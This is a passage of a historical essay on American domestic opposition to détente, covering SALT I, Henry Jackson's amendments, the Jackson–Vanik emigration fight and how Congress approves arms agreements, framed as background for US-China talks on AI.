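# Domestic backlash against détente and Soviet arms control, and what it implies for American talks with China on AI

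## What détente was and how the United States approved arms agreements

Détente was the policy of easing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union through summits, arms agreements and trade. It lasted from about 1969, when Richard Nixon took office, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Nixon designed the American side with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser and later also secretary of state, and Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter continued it in changing forms. Their main partner was Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party. The best-known results were the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreements of May 1972, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them.

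Détente had domestic opponents from early on, both hawks, who favoured strength and pressure toward Moscow, and human rights advocates. Between 1972 and 1988, opponents blocked, amended or discredited several agreements that presidents had already negotiated. Interest in the period has revived because of China. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, an essay from the start of Donald Trump's second term, offers détente as a model for Washington and Beijing. The history is also relevant to American talks with China about AI, because a president who negotiates an agreement abroad may still have to win support for it at home.

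### What each side wanted

When Nixon took office, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in nuclear arms. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by the historians Garrity and Mahan, follows the problem through Nixon's secret White House recordings of 1971. Moscow was quickly adding land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), some of them very large, while Washington had essentially stopped adding missiles, submarines and bombers. Kissinger called the Soviet deployments "scary" and thought they pointed toward a first-strike capability, the power to destroy so many American missiles on the ground that retaliation would be weak. Nixon would have needed money from a Congress already uneasy about defence spending to match the build-up, so an agreement to halt it was appealing. He also wanted the political credit, and often brought up what John F. Kennedy had gained from the 1963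 test ban treaty.

The Vietnam War also pushed Nixon toward détente. Moscow supplied North Vietnam, and Nixon wanted to withdraw American troops without abandoning South Vietnam. Atkinson (2012), in *Securing Peace*, a thesis on détente's chief Senate critic, treats the war as the main reason Nixon and Kissinger sought better relations with Moscow, which might bring concessions at the Paris peace talks. Nixon was also secretly courting China, which had split from the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Kissinger thought the United States could "whipsaw the two of them" by using each communist power's fear of being left out. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the administration's published papers calls this triangular diplomacy.

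Soviet leaders sought détente partly because they wanted Western trade to relieve their economic problems and partly because the arms race was expensive. According to the ChinaFile essay, Brezhnev complained to Ford in 1974 that the billions both countries were spending on weapons would do more good spent on their people. Moscow also worried about China; *SALT agreements signed*, a HISTORY.com article, mentions recent border disputes between the two countries. Détente raised Moscow's standing as well. In the Basic Principles, a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in 1972, each side accepted the other as a legitimate state and promised to treat it as an equal and not to interfere in its internal affairs. For Washington, that meant toning down its criticism of the Soviet human rights record, which became one of the most controversial parts of détente.

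### How linkage was meant to work

Under linkage, progress on one issue depends on the other side's conduct on another. Nixon set out this approach in a letter of 4 February 1969 to his secretaries of state and defence, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He believed that the two sides could not cooperate in one place for long while confronting each other in another. If Washington negotiated on arms alone, Moscow might use the talks as a "safety valve" while it made trouble elsewhere. He concluded that the timing of arms talks should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and at the Paris talks on Vietnam, and that Washington should remain open to holding no arms talks at all.

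Two weeks later, Nixon gave congressional leaders a looser version. He told them that progress on political disputes was not "a condition" of progress on arms and that he only wanted both to move together. This let him decide case by case, but it also allowed anyone else to say he was applying the policy too softly.

In practice Kissinger would slow something Moscow wanted until Moscow moved on something he wanted. In May 1971, when Soviet negotiators tried to settle limits on missile defence before discussing limits on offensive missiles, he had the American ambassador drag out separate talks on the status of Berlin, which Moscow was anxious to conclude. Over the longer run, many such agreements together were supposed to give Soviet leaders so much to lose that they would show more restraint everywhere.

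Both admirers and critics of détente can cite Vietnam. Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours in May 1972 and Brezhnev still received him in Moscow later that month, which suggests that the Soviet leadership valued the relationship. Atkinson credits Brezhnev and Mao Zedong with pressing Hanoi to accept the peace accords of 1973. But North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a conservative critique from the Heritage Foundation, makes a different criticism, that Soviet leaders know a government that has staked its reputation on an arms agreement will be slow to abandon it over violations it can call minor.

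Linkage also assumed that the president controlled the rewards. He controlled summits and the pace of negotiations. Tariffs belonged to Congress.

### The Moscow package of 1972

The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* recounts that President Lyndon Johnson announced arms talks in July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and soon stalled over missile defence. The Soviets wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, while Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time. In early 1971, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately worked out a compromise: a permanent treaty limiting ABMs and a temporary freeze on offensive missiles. They did not tell the secretary of state, the secretary of defence or the chief American negotiator.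 Nixon and Brezhnev signed both agreements on 26 May 1972.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 launchers at each, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. One site could protect the capital and the other a field of ICBMs. The reasoning was that a country without a nationwide shield stays exposed to retaliation, and its rival has less reason to build extra missiles to get through its defenses.

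The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on missile launchers, under which each side could finish those already under construction. Its numbers were unequal, as the text and commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) show:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signing, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
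| Submarine missile launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A country could add launchers at sea beyond its base level, up to its ceiling, only by scrapping an equal number of older ones. Adding the base levels to the ICBMs gives 1,710 American launchers against 2,358 Soviet ones. Supporters defended these figures on the grounds that they left out forces in which the United States led, above all long-range bombers and the aircraft it kept at bases in Europe and Asia. The figures also reflected what the two sides had or were already building, so Nixon was not giving up launchers he had planned to add.

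Each government would check the other's compliance by national technical means (satellites, radars and listening posts outside the other's territory) rather than by inspections on the ground. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

The agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant, and this caused trouble later. The Americans proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic metres. The Soviets refused, saying that both sides knew the difference. The American delegation then declared unilaterally that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, which according to the Heritage Foundation had over 60 per cent more volume than the light missile it replaced. It is hard to call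 this a breach of the agreed text, because Moscow had never accepted the American definition, but it made the assurances that officials had given the Senate in 1972 look naive.

In October 1972, the two governments signed a trade agreement as the economic part of the package. Moscow agreed to pay towards its Lend-Lease debts from the Second World War, and Nixon agreed to seek most-favoured-nation status for Soviet goods, meaning the ordinary, lower tariffs that a country gives most of its trading partners. The lower tariffs required a new law, and Congress would soon tie them to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate.

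### Why equal missiles need not mean equal forces

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. By 1972 the number of launchers no longer showed how many warheads a country had, because MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw-weight, the weight it can deliver toward its targets.

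In an invented example, countries A and B have 100 missiles each. Each of A's missiles can deliver one tonne and each of B's can deliver four, and a warhead with its share of the equipment weighs half a tonne. With one warhead per missile, each country has 100 warheads. If both fit as many warheads as they can, A has 200 and B has 800.

Suppose that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile in its silo. B can target all 100 of A's silos with 25 missiles and keep 75 in reserve. A would have to fire all its missiles to do the same to B. A treaty that gave both countries 100 missiles would not remove this imbalance, and in a crisis A would have to worry about losing its missiles if it waited.

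In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but was already deploying MIRVs, and the encyclopedia article *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* gives it the larger number of missile warheads. The Soviet Union had bigger missiles but had not yet fitted them with MIRVs. Defenders of SALT I could therefore point to the American lead in warheads, while critics could argue that greater throw-weight would eventually give the Soviet Union the lead. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators he saw no possibility that Moscow could destroy anything like 95 per cent of American ICBMs within the agreement's five years. Paul Nitze, another member of the negotiating team, thought the next round should cut large throw-weight missiles because those were the destabilising ones. The two views are compatible, since Smith was talking about the five years of the agreement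 and Nitze about what would follow.

A ban on MIRVs would have removed much of the problem. Some American officials and outside experts argued for one, but Nixon and Kissinger rejected it when only the United States was close to deploying MIRVs. That advantage was brief, because the Soviet Union began deploying four new types of ICBM in 1974, three of them with MIRVs, according to the Heritage Foundation.

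### Treaty, joint resolution or executive agreement

The ChinaFile essay argues that détente never needed a domestic consensus, only some public support and leadership from the top. The events of 1971 and 1972 support this claim for negotiating and signing agreements, since Kissinger kept most of the government uninformed. Approval is different, and depends heavily on the agreement's legal form.

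A treaty is the hardest kind of arms agreement to approve. The president submits it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full Senate or take no action. If the committee reports it, the full Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's advice and consent for the president to ratify the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), consent requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting, but proposals to amend the treaty's text or attach reservations about its meaning need only a simple majority. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. If 90 vote, it needs 60, so 31 can block it. When all 100 senators vote, opponents can therefore stop a treaty by finding 34 votes against it, or try to stop it by finding 51 votes to add something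 the other country will not accept.

The two-thirds rule also changes whom the president has to persuade. A president's party rarely holds 67 seats, so the president usually needs votes from the other party, and the last senator needed is much more sceptical than the average one. That senator can ask for something in return, such as a new weapons programme. Political scientists call this a side payment.

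The second route is ordinary legislation. Congress can approve an agreement by a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or it can authorise a type of agreement in advance. The president needs fewer votes in the Senate this way but also needs the support of the House of Representatives.

The president can also conclude an executive agreement on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in Congress. Executive agreements, including those that Congress authorises, are now the norm. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) cites research that found that treaties made up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since the Second World War. Presidents also make non-binding commitments, and claim the power to do so without Congress. Congress does not always accept this. The Iran Nuclear Agreement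 Review Act of 2015 required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for congressional review.

A 1961 law barred the president from committing the United States to limit its arms except by treaty or through legislation passed by Congress. Nixon therefore sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, amended the resolution to demand that any future treaty set equal numbers for both countries.

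### What else Congress controls

Congress can influence a policy of détente without voting on an arms agreement. It sets tariffs and can restrict the government-backed credits that help foreign buyers pay for American goods, so it controlled the commercial side of the bargain with Moscow. The Senate also confirms ambassadors and agency heads by simple majority, and senators can use confirmation hearings to challenge a president's arms policy before there is any agreement to vote on.

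Control of the budget gave Congress leverage over Nixon even during the talks. He believed Moscow would limit its missiles only if it expected the United States to build Safeguard, a missile defence system planned for up to 12 sites, and he pressed senators of both parties not to cut it. In May 1971 his White House also lobbied hard against a proposal by Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, to halve the number of American troops in Europe. The Senate voted it down on 19 May, the day before Nixon announced his breakthrough on SALT. In these fights the pressure came from doves, who favoured conciliation and lower military spending, and it threatened to take away what Nixon was bargaining with.

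Hawks tied SALT I to spending on new weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had warned Nixon in 1971 that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get money for strategic weapons. The following year he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the American deterrent would remain adequate under SALT I if Congress approved the administration's weapons plans, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a missile defence project called Site Defense. But he could not bind later Congresses or presidents to those plans. According to the Heritage Foundation, only Trident was still viable by 1977, when SALT I's Interim Agreement expired. Carter had cancelled the B-1 that year, two years before he asked the Senate to approve SALT II.

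## The break among Democrats: Henry Jackson and the SALT I vote, 1972–1974

Before he became the Senate's leading critic of détente, Henry Jackson was one of Nixon's most useful Democratic allies on defence. He was a New Deal liberal who supported national health insurance and had a strong environmental record. He was also a hawk, nicknamed "the senator from Boeing" after the aircraft maker in his home state. In December 1968 Nixon offered to make him secretary of defence. Jackson declined, and went on to lead the Senate fight for the Safeguard missile defence system. According to Atkinson, a 1969 attempt to cut Safeguard from twelve sites to two failed 51 to 49.

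Most Senate Democrats were moving the other way. Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the air force, turned against the Vietnam War and then against Safeguard. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had argued in 1966 that the Soviet Union was now a conservative power with a stake in the status quo. Nixon and Kissinger held a similar view, so on arms control Nixon was often closer to antiwar liberals than to Jackson, who voted for his weapons programs.

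### Jackson's quarrel with SALT I

Jackson was open to arms agreements and proposed one on the Senate floor in March 1971. Under his proposal, the United States would stop deploying Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union would stop deploying new ICBMs, including those under construction. Each side could protect its land-based missiles, but neither could build a missile defence for its population. He wanted later agreements to reduce arsenals rather than cap them.

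SALT I let Moscow finish the launchers it was building and limited Safeguard, the American missile-defence programme, to two sites. Jackson had used up much of his goodwill with other Democrats by backing Safeguard. On 19 May 1972, a week before the signing, Kissinger told Nixon that Jackson "went through the roof" on hearing the terms and said "I'm through with you all", though he then promised not to oppose the agreement. Nixon worried about returning from Moscow and "having the hawks as enemies". The exchange is in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

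When Nixon signed, Jackson issued a statement arguing that the agreement froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in missile payload and left Moscow free to multiply its warheads. Kissinger answered him point by point in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which he sent to his deputy from Moscow. He thought Jackson should have compared the agreement with no agreement, rather than with an ideal one. Without SALT I, Moscow could have gone on deploying the SS-9, its heavy ICBM, and built about 25 more missile submarines. The United States had no programme that would have raised its payload within five years, so it was giving up nothing it had planned.

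That is a good answer on launchers and submarines but a weaker one on warheads. Kissinger wrote that only a ban on MIRVs would have solved the warhead problem and that it was "unobtainable". But he and Nixon had rejected such a ban while the United States was ahead, and Jackson had proposed stopping American MIRV deployment a year earlier.

### The amendment

Jackson at first wanted to defeat both the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, but few senators would vote against arms control in an election year, and in the end only two opposed them (Arms Control Wonk, *The Jackson Amendment*, 2009). He used the Armed Services Committee's hearings to build a record against SALT I. Other senators did not always attend. The transcript of testimony by Van Cleave, a political scientist from the University of Southern California, lists only two senators as present, Jackson and the chairman, John Stennis,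 along with Jackson's aide Richard Perle (Van Cleave, 1972, in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*).

Perle and Dorothy Fosdick, Jackson's senior foreign policy adviser, then worked out an amendment to the joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In it, Congress urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American long-range nuclear forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. Fulbright, Symington and Edmund Muskie opposed it, arguing that the two countries' forces should be equal "in a larger sense and not system by system", since each was ahead in different weapons.

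Jackson changed his definition of equality during the debate. On 3 August he asked for both sides to have the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers with allowance for throw-weight, and on 7 September he included long-range bombers. A treaty could meet one of these definitions and fail another, since equal numbers of missiles might still leave Moscow ahead in throw-weight. A president could therefore negotiate equal ceilings, as the wording seemed to require, and Jackson could still judge the treaty unequal.

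Arms Control Wonk argues that Jackson intended this. He chose language that was hard to oppose, and as its author he became the judge of whether presidents had lived up to it. He later judged that Carter had not, even though SALT II set equal ceilings. Other opponents used the same test. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) includes an excerpt from *The SALT Syndrome*, a "peace through strength" group's film against SALT II. In it, one speaker complains that the treaty fails Jackson's standard.

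### Why Nixon accepted it

Nixon and Kissinger disliked the amendment because it narrowed what they could offer in the next round of talks. According to Atkinson, they accepted it because Jackson threatened to withdraw his support for both SALT I and the Trident submarine. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, thought this was a poor reason because he expected Jackson to vote for Trident whatever happened to SALT.

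The amendment also did Nixon little harm in the short run, because it expressed the wishes of Congress without binding him. His press secretary, Ron Ziegler, told reporters that the administration would take it seriously in preparing for SALT II but that it was not part of the agreement Nixon had signed. With an election weeks away, a promise about a future treaty was an easy way for Nixon to keep the hawks' support for the current one.

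Nixon also took an interest in getting Jackson's amendment through the House. The House had approved the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview, before the Senate adopted Jackson's language, so the two chambers had to agree on a single text. On 18 September Nixon spoke with Jackson about the House members who would negotiate that text and about what the administration might do, according to a tape log from the Richard Nixon Foundation. A minute later he discussed the amendment with William Timmons, his aide for congressional relations. The logs list only topics, so what Nixon promised is unknown.

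The bargain angered liberals who had supported SALT I. Symington complained to Kissinger in October that after the president signed the agreement, Laird had demanded weapons in return for it, Jackson had called it a bad deal, and the administration had ended up backing Jackson.

### The purge at the arms control agency

Smith headed both the SALT delegation and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small federal agency that advised the president on arms talks and helped conduct them. After the vote, several people who had worked on SALT I lost their posts or their chances of promotion. Smith later accused Jackson of destroying the careers of officials at the State and Defense Departments. Atkinson, who is sympathetic to Jackson, calls that a strong accusation but accepts that Jackson blocked the promotions of Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat on the delegation, and General Royal Allison,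 its military member. According to Atkinson, Jackson also had a say in choosing the new negotiators, including his ally General Edward Rowny.

Nixon's tapes put Jackson close to these decisions. On 30 September 1972 he met with Nixon and Kissinger in the Oval Office. According to the Richard Nixon Foundation's log, they discussed the agency, Smith, Rowny's background and views, and a possible firing in connection with Garthoff, including its timing around the election. A second log records that Jackson, Garthoff, Rowny and "hard liners" came up when Nixon and Kissinger talked again later that morning. The foundation's log of a December conversation, *Tape 822, Conversation 11 (822-011)*, lists "Jackson's recommendations" on the agency alongside staff cuts, the agency's possible elimination and the "disloyalty" of supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent that year.

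Jackson helped choose some of the people who would negotiate the next treaty, though he probably did not have to press very hard. Nixon and Kissinger had kept Smith out of their most important negotiations and disparaged him in private, and Nixon suspected the permanent staff of leaking. Smith left the government early in 1973, and his deputy at the agency, Philip Farley, gave up his post later that year. U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, took over the SALT delegation, and Rowny replaced Allison on it.

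### The Democrats who rejected McGovern

Jackson had also run for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1972. New party rules gave more weight to young people, minorities and antiwar activists, who were unlikely to choose a candidate to Nixon's right on the Soviet Union. McGovern, a senator from South Dakota, wanted to leave Vietnam and make deep cuts in defence spending. Jackson attacked the "New Left Establishment" supporting McGovern and was the last rival still in the race at the convention.

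McGovern then lost 49 of the 50 states to Nixon, which convinced Jackson's supporters that the party had to reverse course. Within weeks, a group of them founded the Coalition for a Democratic Majority to win the party back from McGovern's wing. Ben Wattenberg, who had advised Jackson's campaign, was a leading organiser. Other prominent members were Norman Podhoretz, editor of the magazine *Commentary*; the writer Midge Decter; the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick; and Eugene Rostow, a former senior State Department official under Johnson. Many members had ties to the trade unions, whose leader, George Meany, was fiercely anti-communist.

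These neoconservative Democrats kept much of the older liberal programme, including support for unions, civil rights and social spending, but objected to what they saw as their party's new shame about American power. Jackson said in 1971 that American society was not "guilty, imperialistic, and oppressive" (quoted in Binyamini, 2022, *Henry "Scoop" Jackson and the Jewish Cold Warriors*).

The historian Justin Vaïsse has called Jackson's office a "nursery for neoconservatives". Fosdick brought long experience to it. Perle, a protégé of the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, knew the weapons well. He and another young analyst, Paul Wolfowitz, had helped prepare Jackson's case for Safeguard. Few other senators had aides who could challenge the administration on throw-weight and silo dimensions. Elliott Abrams, Douglas Feith and Frank Gaffney also worked for Jackson during the 1970s, and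 several of this circle later served under Ronald Reagan.

### Their case against détente

Their argument began with Soviet aims. The Soviet Union had crushed reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968, armed North Vietnam and continued its missile build-up while it negotiated. In April 1971 Jackson told newspaper editors that Soviet leaders used confrontation and negotiation together, and that growing strength would make them better at both. On this view, Brezhnev could get everything he wanted from détente without giving up any ambition abroad.

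The critics also thought that agreements lulled democracies but not dictatorships. In their view, a Soviet leader could sign a treaty and go on building whatever it allowed, while an American president who signed one would tell voters that the danger had eased, and Congress would then cut the defence budget. Two conservative senators, Peter Dominick and James Buckley, warned Kissinger before the summit that a freeze would make it harder to get money for new submarines. Weapons programmes that Laird had promised in 1972 were later lost, which gave this warning some support. But Congress had been trying to cut defence since the late 1960s, mainly because of Vietnam, and had nearly defeated Safeguard three years before SALT I, so the agreement can have been only part of the cause.

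Their third argument concerned human rights. Nixon and Kissinger played down Soviet repression to protect the talks. The neoconservatives thought this was wrong, and imprudent because it gave up one of the West's chief advantages over a government that could not let its citizens speak freely or leave. They also doubted that such a government would keep its word to foreigners. By arguing from human rights, they could present opposition to détente as a liberal cause.

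### Kissinger's reply

Kissinger thought the Soviet Union was a permanent rival with a large nuclear arsenal, so the practical choice was between managing the rivalry and leaving it unchecked. He did not claim that Soviet aims had changed. In June 1972, in remarks that the Heritage Foundation reprinted, he told members of Congress that SALT was "linked organically, to a chain of agreements". By this logic, if Moscow cheated on one agreement, it would put the whole relationship at risk, including the parts it valued most.

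Kissinger also rejected Jackson's idea of equality. At his confirmation hearings as secretary of state in September 1973, he told senators that equality in every missile programme was unattainable and that overall strength mattered more. He said the United States was ahead overall but would fall behind if the arms race continued without limits.

On human rights, Kissinger told the Foreign Relations Committee in September 1974 that preventing nuclear war was itself a moral aim and that the United States had limited power to change how another great power governed itself. He preferred to raise individual cases privately.

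Kissinger expected the Soviets to show more restraint as agreements accumulated, but nobody could test that in 1973, while Jackson could point to Soviet missiles already in silos. Kissinger's argument also depended on Congress paying for new weapons and allowing the trade he had promised Moscow, and he controlled neither decision.

### Attack from both sides

The usual ways of handling criticism from the other party did not work well against Jackson, a Democrat. Presidents can dismiss such criticism as partisan, hold their own party together and win over a few moderates. But Nixon had wanted Jackson in the cabinet and had praised his judgement on defence. Republicans could not easily unite against Jackson either, because conservatives like Dominick shared his doubts.

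The liberals, by contrast, resented Nixon's secrecy and wanted fewer weapons, and many of them cared about Soviet dissidents. What Nixon did to satisfy one group tended to annoy the other. Trident reassured hawks, but Symington saw it as an arms race by other means. A softer line toward Moscow might have pleased some doves, but it gave Jackson a human rights argument that other doves found persuasive.

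The two-thirds rule for treaties makes such a combination dangerous. If 20 senators oppose a treaty as too generous to Moscow and 15 oppose it because it permits too many weapons, their 35 votes are enough to defeat it, even though the two groups disagree about almost everything. If the president wins over five of the hawks by promising a new missile, he may lose five more doves and still face 35 opponents.

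Kissinger later dated the weakening of support for détente to 1973, when war in the Middle East and the treatment of Soviet dissidents and Jews became prominent issues. Atkinson objects that Jackson had opposed the policy from the start. Both are probably right, because Jackson's views were not new but more people were now ready to listen to them. The Watergate scandal was also weakening the authority Nixon could have used to answer him.

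In 1972 the liberals had mostly supported SALT I and voted against Jackson's amendment, so the two groups had not yet combined. But Jackson had already found an issue that could unite them. On 26 September he asked Jewish leaders in Washington to support a second amendment, which would deny the Soviet Union trade benefits unless it let its Jewish citizens emigrate.

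## The Jackson–Vanik amendment: trade tied to emigration, 1972–1975

Jackson's second amendment began as a response to a Soviet tax. On 3 August 1972, about two months after Nixon left Moscow, Soviet visa offices posted the fees that educated citizens would have to pay to emigrate. A university graduate had to pay between 4,500 and 12,000 roubles, depending on the diploma, at a time when a young engineer or scientist earned 100 to 120 roubles a month. People with advanced degrees had to pay thousands more. These figures come from the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a former refusenik (a Soviet Jew whom the authorities would not let leave).

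Soviet officials called the tax repayment for a free education. According to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, Kissinger later attributed it to Moscow's hope of repairing relations with Egypt, which had expelled its Soviet advisers, by restricting Jewish emigration. The Wende Museum chapter suggests that the KGB, the Soviet security service, thought Nixon cared too much about détente to object. Whatever the motive, the timing embarrassed Nixon because it looked as if Brezhnev had waited for him to go home.

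### The coalition behind the amendment

Jackson's plan to withhold lower tariffs until Moscow let its citizens emigrate was also a form of linkage, but it concerned how the Soviet Union treated its own people rather than how it acted abroad. Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, sponsored the House version.

The amendment's supporters had different reasons for backing it. Jewish organisations wanted to help Soviet Jews. The AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, opposed communism and feared losing jobs to imports. Immigrants from Eastern Europe opposed Soviet rule in the countries they had left. Liberals could support the amendment as a human rights measure, and conservatives could use it to vote against détente without voting against an arms agreement. The number of House sponsors rose from 144 in January 1973 to 238, a majority, by early February. More than three-quarters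 of the Senate eventually signed on.

Buyon (2018), in *A Cacophony of Voices*, argues that Jackson led the Jewish organisations often credited with the amendment, and that they were badly divided. The events of April 1973 support him. Nixon invited 15 Jewish leaders to the White House and told them, "You'll save more Jews my way." Afterwards they issued a statement that thanked him but did not mention the amendment. According to Binyamini, Perle complained that they had "melted like butter". Perle and other Senate and House aides then turned to younger grassroots activists, who asked Jews in the Soviet Union to intervene. More than 100 Soviet Jews wrote to the American leaders urging them to stand firm, and on 2 May the leaders endorsed the amendment.

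American companies hoping to sell to the Soviet Union opposed the Jackson–Vanik amendment and arranged for Soviet officials to meet members of Congress, according to Larry Haas Online's *Recalling the lesson of Jackson-Vanik*. Even Vanik wavered after talking to Georgii Arbatov, the director of a Moscow institute on the United States. A former refusenik recalls that Vanik came to Moscow and tried to talk Jewish activists out of supporting the amendment.

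### Brezhnev gives up the tax

Jackson formally introduced the amendment on 16 March 1973, and four days later the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, discussed it. The Wende Museum chapter reprints part of the minutes, in which Brezhnev complained that the emigration tax was spoiling his visit to Washington, due that June. He read out figures showing that 912 of the 28,816 Jews who left in 1972 had paid the tax, and that the state had collected about 4.4 million roubles. He then gave the smaller sum for early 1973 and asked, "Why do we need this million?"

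The Politburo agreed to stop collecting the tax but did not repeal the law, and collection stopped the next day. Brezhnev did not want written instructions, because officials "might blurt out that these are tactical steps".

Nixon told members of Congress that this made the amendment unnecessary. Jackson disagreed because Moscow could bring the tax back and was still refusing many applicants who owed no tax. In September the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, published an open letter urging Congress to adopt the amendment. He argued that the two countries could not trust each other unless Soviet citizens had at least the right to leave. His support made it harder for liberals to dismiss the amendment as a cold warrior's tactic. The House passed a trade bill containing it in December 1973.

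### Kissinger between Jackson and Moscow

The House bill barred the president from granting Moscow normal tariffs while Moscow restricted emigration. Kissinger wanted a waiver that would let the president suspend this rule. Jackson would accept one only if Moscow promised to let more people emigrate, but Soviet leaders insisted that emigration was their own affair. To get around this, Kissinger negotiated with Jackson and the Soviets separately.

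Kissinger later testified that he had discussed emigration with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Geneva in April 1974, in Cyprus in May and in Moscow in July (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep JM-V Legislation Intact*). In Washington he bargained with Jackson and two other senators, the Democrat Abraham Ribicoff and the Republican Jacob Javits. Jackson said afterwards that they had "purposely avoided negotiating with the Russians" (quoted in the same agency's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*).

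Jackson asked for 60,000 emigrants a year, up from about 35,000 in 1973. He also wanted a detailed list of the obstacles that Soviet officials would stop putting in applicants' way. One obstacle was the rule that an adult needed a parent's consent to leave, which Kissinger singled out in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* to Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August 1974.

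This arrangement let all three sides put off their disagreement as long as nobody compared their versions in public. Gromyko could say that he had only described Soviet practice, Kissinger could pass the description on as an assurance, and Jackson could hold Moscow to it as a promise.

### The letters of October 1974

*Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains the two letters that Kissinger and Jackson exchanged on 18 October. Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" that Soviet officials would not punish people for applying to leave, for instance by having them dismissed or demoted, would process applications in order, without regard to religion or profession, and would leave the exit tax suspended. He gave no figure for future emigration, but assumed that it would rise promptly from the 1973 level and keep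 rising until it matched the number of applicants.

In his reply, Jackson said he would treat 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and understood that Ford would do the same. He added that people who had had access to secrets should be able to leave within three years of their last access. Kissinger had agreed only that Jackson's understandings would be "among the considerations" when Ford used the waiver.

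Jackson released the letters the same day. In *Statement by Senator Henry M. Jackson*, Jackson (1974) announced "an unprecedented measure" to bring freedom to people seeking new homes. He said 60,000 was not a quota and that he expected more, because over 130,000 people were already waiting.

Three days later Ford's press secretary told reporters that Moscow's assurances contained no specific numbers. That day Perle telephoned Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the State Department counselor. Sonnenfeldt (1974) reported to Kissinger in *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State* that Jackson had heard from American business executives that Moscow would have to repudiate the agreement because of the talk of numbers. Perle warned that if it did, Jackson would publish a list of 120,000 known applicants. Sonnenfeldt answered that Jackson had caused the problem by not letting the letters stand without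 comment.

Publicity gave Soviet leaders a reason to back out, since it made them look as if they had changed their laws on a senator's orders. But Jackson was asking Congress to give up a restriction it had the votes to impose, and other members needed to know what they were getting in return. Congress would also need a standard for deciding later whether to renew the waiver.

Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter in Moscow on 26 October, objecting that the published exchange created a "distorted impression". He wrote that Moscow had given no assurances and that the number of people wanting to leave was in fact falling. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing on 3 December, published as *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974), Kissinger warned senators that Moscow would repudiate any claim of a formal agreement. The warning was sound, but he did not tell them that Gromyko had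 already done so privately in the letter.

The Senate passed the trade bill ten days later. On 18 December the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter, according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. The State Department replied that the letter did not change the understandings. On 20 December both houses approved the final bill with overwhelming support from both parties. Ford signed it on 3 January 1975, though he criticised its language as discriminatory.

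### How the law worked

The amendment became part of the Trade Act of 1974. According to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*, it covered every "nonmarket economy" country, in practice the communist states, except those that already had normal tariffs when the law took effect. It did not mention Jews or the Soviet Union.

A country failed the emigration test if it did any one of three things:

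- denied its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
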